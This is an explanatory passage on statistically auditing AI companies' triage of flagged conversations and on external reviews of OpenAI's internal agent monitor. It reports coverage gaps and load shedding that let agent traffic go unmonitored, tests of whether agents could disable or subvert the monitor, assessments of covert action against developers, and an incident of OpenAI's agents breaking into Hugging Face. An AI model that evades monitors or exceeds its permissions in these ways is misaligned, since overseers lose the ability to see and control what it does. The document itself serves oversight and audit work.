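A triage rule produces evidence only about the cases it selects. If the imaginary service reads 720 flags and finds 50 real cases, it still doesn't know how many of the other 9,370 flags were real. It can't assume the same rate, because the rule selected those 720 for being more suspicious than the rest. That rate would mean about 650 real cases among the unread flags, seven times as many as there are in the whole day's flags. The true number is about 40, but a real company could find that out only by reading flags that its rule had passed over.

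### What an empty sample shows

Suppose the service draws 300 unread flags at random, spends 50 hours reading them and finds no real case. If a share p of the unread flags is real, the chance that n of them contain no real case is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small shares it is close to 3/n.

| Unread flags read, with no real case found | 95% upper bound | Real cases a day that the rule could still be missing |
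|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 94 |
| 2,160 (72 a day for 30 days) | 0.14% | 13 |
| 26,280 (72 a day for a year) | 0.011% | 1 |

If the service reads a random 300 of the 9,370 unread flags and finds no real cases, it can be about 95% confident that the unread flags contain no more than 94. That tells it almost nothing, since a whole day's flags contain fewer than 94 real cases. If 40 of the unread flags are real, a random 300 will include none of them 28% of the time, and a manager could easily take that result as proof that the rule was working.

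The random audit slice of 72 flags a day does better. At the imaginary service it would find about nine real cases in 30 days, which implies 39 missed cases a day. Nine is still a small number, so the 95% range runs from about 18 to 74 a day. After a year the range narrows to between 32 and 47, provided neither the rule nor the traffic has changed.

An audit sample large enough for the whole queue can be far too small for one part of it. A language with 200 unread flags a day would get about 46 of the month's audit readings. If none of those 46 flags were real, the upper bound on the share of real cases among the language's unread flags would be 6.5%, or 13 missed cases a day. Guaranteeing the language at least ten random readings a day would lower that bound to 1%, or two missed cases a day.

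These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every real case they read. If they overlook one in three, the table's bound of 13 a day rises to about 20. Only about one flag in 240 in the audit slice is real, and people tend to miss targets that rare.

Reading a random sample is an impractical way to find real cases among conversations that the detector never flagged. About ten in 10 million are real, so the service would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. That would take all 20 reviewers more than 11 years.

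### Which tool suits which gap

| Gap | Tool |
|---|---|
| Flags that nobody read | Random sample |
| Conversations that nothing flagged | Sample weighted towards risk, planted test cases |
| Cases that a reviewer closed wrongly | Second reading |
| Users wrongly banned | Appeals, plus a recheck of random bans |
| Serious harm that came to light later | Matching against known incidents |

A weighted sample takes more from the places where real cases are likelier. Leaving aside the high-ranked flags that the additions to the rule displaced, the service's unread flags fall into two bands. There are 1,280 just below the cut-off, of which 1% are real, and 8,090 near the bottom, of which 0.25% are real. Suppose the service reads 36 a day from each band and in 30 days finds 11 real cases in the upper band and three in the lower. Scaling up 14 finds in 2,160 readings would give 61 missed cases a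 day. That is too high, because the service sampled the upper band much more heavily. To correct for this, it counts each find in inverse proportion to the chance π that the flag had of entering the sample:

estimated real cases = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the real cases found.

In the upper band π is 36/1,280, so each find represents about 36 real cases. In the lower band π is 36/8,090, so each find represents about 225. The total is about 1,070 for the month, or 36 a day.

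Weighting the sample this way finds nearly twice as many real cases as a plain random sample of the same size, which helps the people those cases concern. But it doesn't make the estimate any more precise, because finding one more case in the lower band would raise the estimate by more than seven cases a day. The most precise split would be about 17 readings from the upper band and 55 from the lower, which would improve precision by only about 5% over a plain sample.

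Weighting helps much more with conversations that were never flagged. If the 100,000 that scored just below the detector's threshold contain eight of the ten real ones, 37,500 readings give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take the team 52 days instead of 11 years, and a language model could do the first reading, as one did in the study of the mental-health chatbot Ash. OpenAI has a similar method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluations. The company can estimate the total from a sample chosen by software only if it knows each case's chance of selection and every case had some chance, which conversations it never logged did not.

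Planted cases avoid the problem of rarity because the tester knows the right answer in advance. If the service plants 100 realistic dangerous conversations and the detector flags 90, its true catch rate for conversations like these is probably between 82% and 95%. With 90 real cases among the flags, that implies between 5 and 19 unflagged ones a day. The same test can show whether the ranking put the planted cases above the cut-off, how long they waited and whether the reviewer recognised them. Somebody has to be able to stop a planted case before it reaches the police. The weakness of this method is that testers plant the dangers they can imagine, which may well be the same ones the detector's designers imagined.

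A second reading checks the reviewers. The service dismisses about 670 cases a day after reading them. If a second person rereads 300 of a month's dismissals and disagrees with three, the service is wrongly dismissing between one and 19 cases a day. The second reader shouldn't know the first verdict, and some confirmed cases should be mixed in so that she can't guess it. A second reading won't catch errors caused by a bad guideline if both readers follow it.

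Appeals can reveal wrongful bans only among people who appeal, but rechecking a random sample of the other bans would take little work and make it possible to estimate the rest. Anthropic banned about 11 million accounts in the first half of 2026 that did not appeal. If it rechecked 1,000 of them and found ten mistakes, the number of wrongful bans in this group would probably be between 53,000 and 201,000. At ten minutes each, the rechecks would take one reviewer about 28 days. Adding the acknowledged reversals would give a plausible range of about 95,000 to 243,000 for all wrongful bans, whereas the published totals are compatible with anything from 42,000 to more than 2 million.

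Of these tools, only known incidents show the actual outcome. A reviewer who reads an old flag can judge whether it deserved attention, but not whether the user would have hurt anyone. Suppose a company learns from court cases and news reports that 12 of its users committed serious violence last year. If it had flagged nine of them and read only four of those flags, it had a detection problem with three users, a capacity problem with five, and perhaps too high a threshold for the other four. The company can't calculate a miss rate from these cases, because they don't include attacks it helped to prevent. It also learns of them late, sometimes after it has deleted the logs.

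### The records an auditor needs

An outsider can do little of this checking without the company's records. The table lists the most important records, with the closest figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

| Record | Closest public figure |
|---|---|
| Flags received | About 100,000 a week for AI activity inside Anthropic; about 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents |
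| Share read by a person | About 50 of Anthropic's 100,000 |
| Waiting times, including the longest | Median hours for reports from OpenAI's EU users |
| Flags auto-cleared | By subtraction, about 99,950 of Anthropic's weekly flags went unread |
| Decisions by language and type | OpenAI's actions in the EU by type of violation |
| Every change of threshold | OpenAI's statement that it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account, with no date for the change |

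The best figures for flags and readings therefore concern AI systems that the companies run internally. OpenAI's tables for the EU do cover users, but they are hard to audit because they give the median time to take action, which leaves out reports that nobody has acted on. If a company acts on 60 of 100 reports within an hour and never reaches the other 40, it can publish a median of under an hour. The longest wait, or the number of reports still open after a month, would reveal the problem.

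OpenAI sorts incoming reports by what the user alleged but acts on the violation it finds, which may belong to a different category, so dividing a category's actions by its reports can give a meaningless rate. The tables count a warning as a suspension of service, and they count two actions on the same piece of content separately. The tables for moderation on OpenAI's own initiative count only measures taken, so they omit flags that software closed as harmless. An auditor needs the individual cases, with a time stamp for each step.

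OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. These reports could fill some of these gaps and allow comparisons over time, but the comparisons will be hard to interpret unless each report also lists changes to the rules. The most useful addition would be the result of a random audit of unread flags, giving the number read and the number that turned out to be real, neither of which would help an attacker.

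### METR's review of OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI claimed that its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, one of the few oversight figures that outsiders have been able to examine. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, ending on 11 August, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, worked inside the company. They could see its code, its documentation and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

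The coverage figures are for the system as it stood on and before 21 July.

| Internal activity | Share eligible for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agents | 99.2% |
| All agents using strong models through OpenAI's Responses API | 75% to 94% |
| Reinforcement-learning runs, which train a model by rewarding success | Not covered when the review began |

The figure for all agents is a rough estimate that leaves out agents on an internal research service whose traffic METR could not measure. OpenAI's claim concerned only coding agents, so this figure doesn't contradict it.

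"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Errors, bugs or load shedding (dropping some work when a system is overloaded) could still have stopped some of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). Load shedding in a monitor is a triage rule that by default allows whatever the monitor skips, and it would take effect at the busiest times.

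METR also estimated that one gap had left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the review and closed it during the review. Together, the estimates imply that about 89% of Codex traffic reached the monitor in those months. If trajectories followed the same pattern, about 2 million in every 20 million would have gone unchecked, compared with 20,000 at the coverage OpenAI had claimed. The claim could still have been accurate in March. METR's estimate is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it, which is a good reason to decide what to record before anyone asks for an audit.

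Some results were reassuring. The monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests, according to information OpenAI showed the researchers, and with minor exceptions it received everything the agent had seen. The exercise mainly examined how much activity the monitor covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. It was not designed to measure how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitor receives but fails to flag, or how well people handle the alerts.

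The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim or measured the coverage of the expanded system. Outsiders also know much less than the researchers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page redacted version, and the public got a short summary. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion", and that METR had no independent right to describe what was removed.

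METR has had better terms elsewhere. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. In March, METR (2026) described a similar three-week test of some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. It found several vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since patched, and judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's published report on sabotage risk. A verdict like that is more useful to readers because they can see which public claims held up under the test.

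### Embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the announcements that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, quotes and summarises.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
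| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | May sample training and monitoring records and set its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

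METR's assessment comes closest to auditing a triage rule, because METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. A second, broader assessment of the monitor itself depends on an agreement about the assessment's scope.

Apollo's publication terms improve on those of the summer exercise. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. It may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, and readers will know that something is missing but not what it is.

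*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a flaw that somebody could exploit, but it would be much harder to justify for a finding that the company had left most of its flags unread.

Critics consider the access far too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of assessment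 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, which is a legitimate worry for OpenAI too.

Restricting auditors' conversations with staff seriously hampers an audit of triage. Logs show that a reviewer closed a case in 40 seconds, but auditors may have to talk to her to learn that her manager had told the team to clear the backlog by Friday. Staff are also likely to remember a threshold change that nobody recorded.

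A larger gap is in what the initial assessments cover. They examine models during training and internal use, but not the queue of users' conversations flagged for violence, the appeals of banned users or how long either group waits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. Human review of dangerous conversations is arguably a safety control too, so a later phase could include it.

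Assessors also run short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Checking a random sample of that output by hand would show how often it was wrong, but would take some of the six days.

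Apollo's six people have much longer, but if they did nothing else for four months, they could read only about 18,000 trajectories, at ten minutes each and six hours a day. If they chose the trajectories at random and found no attempt at subversion, the upper bound on the rate of attempts would be about 0.016%. At that rate, 20 million trajectories would contain more than 3,000 attempts.
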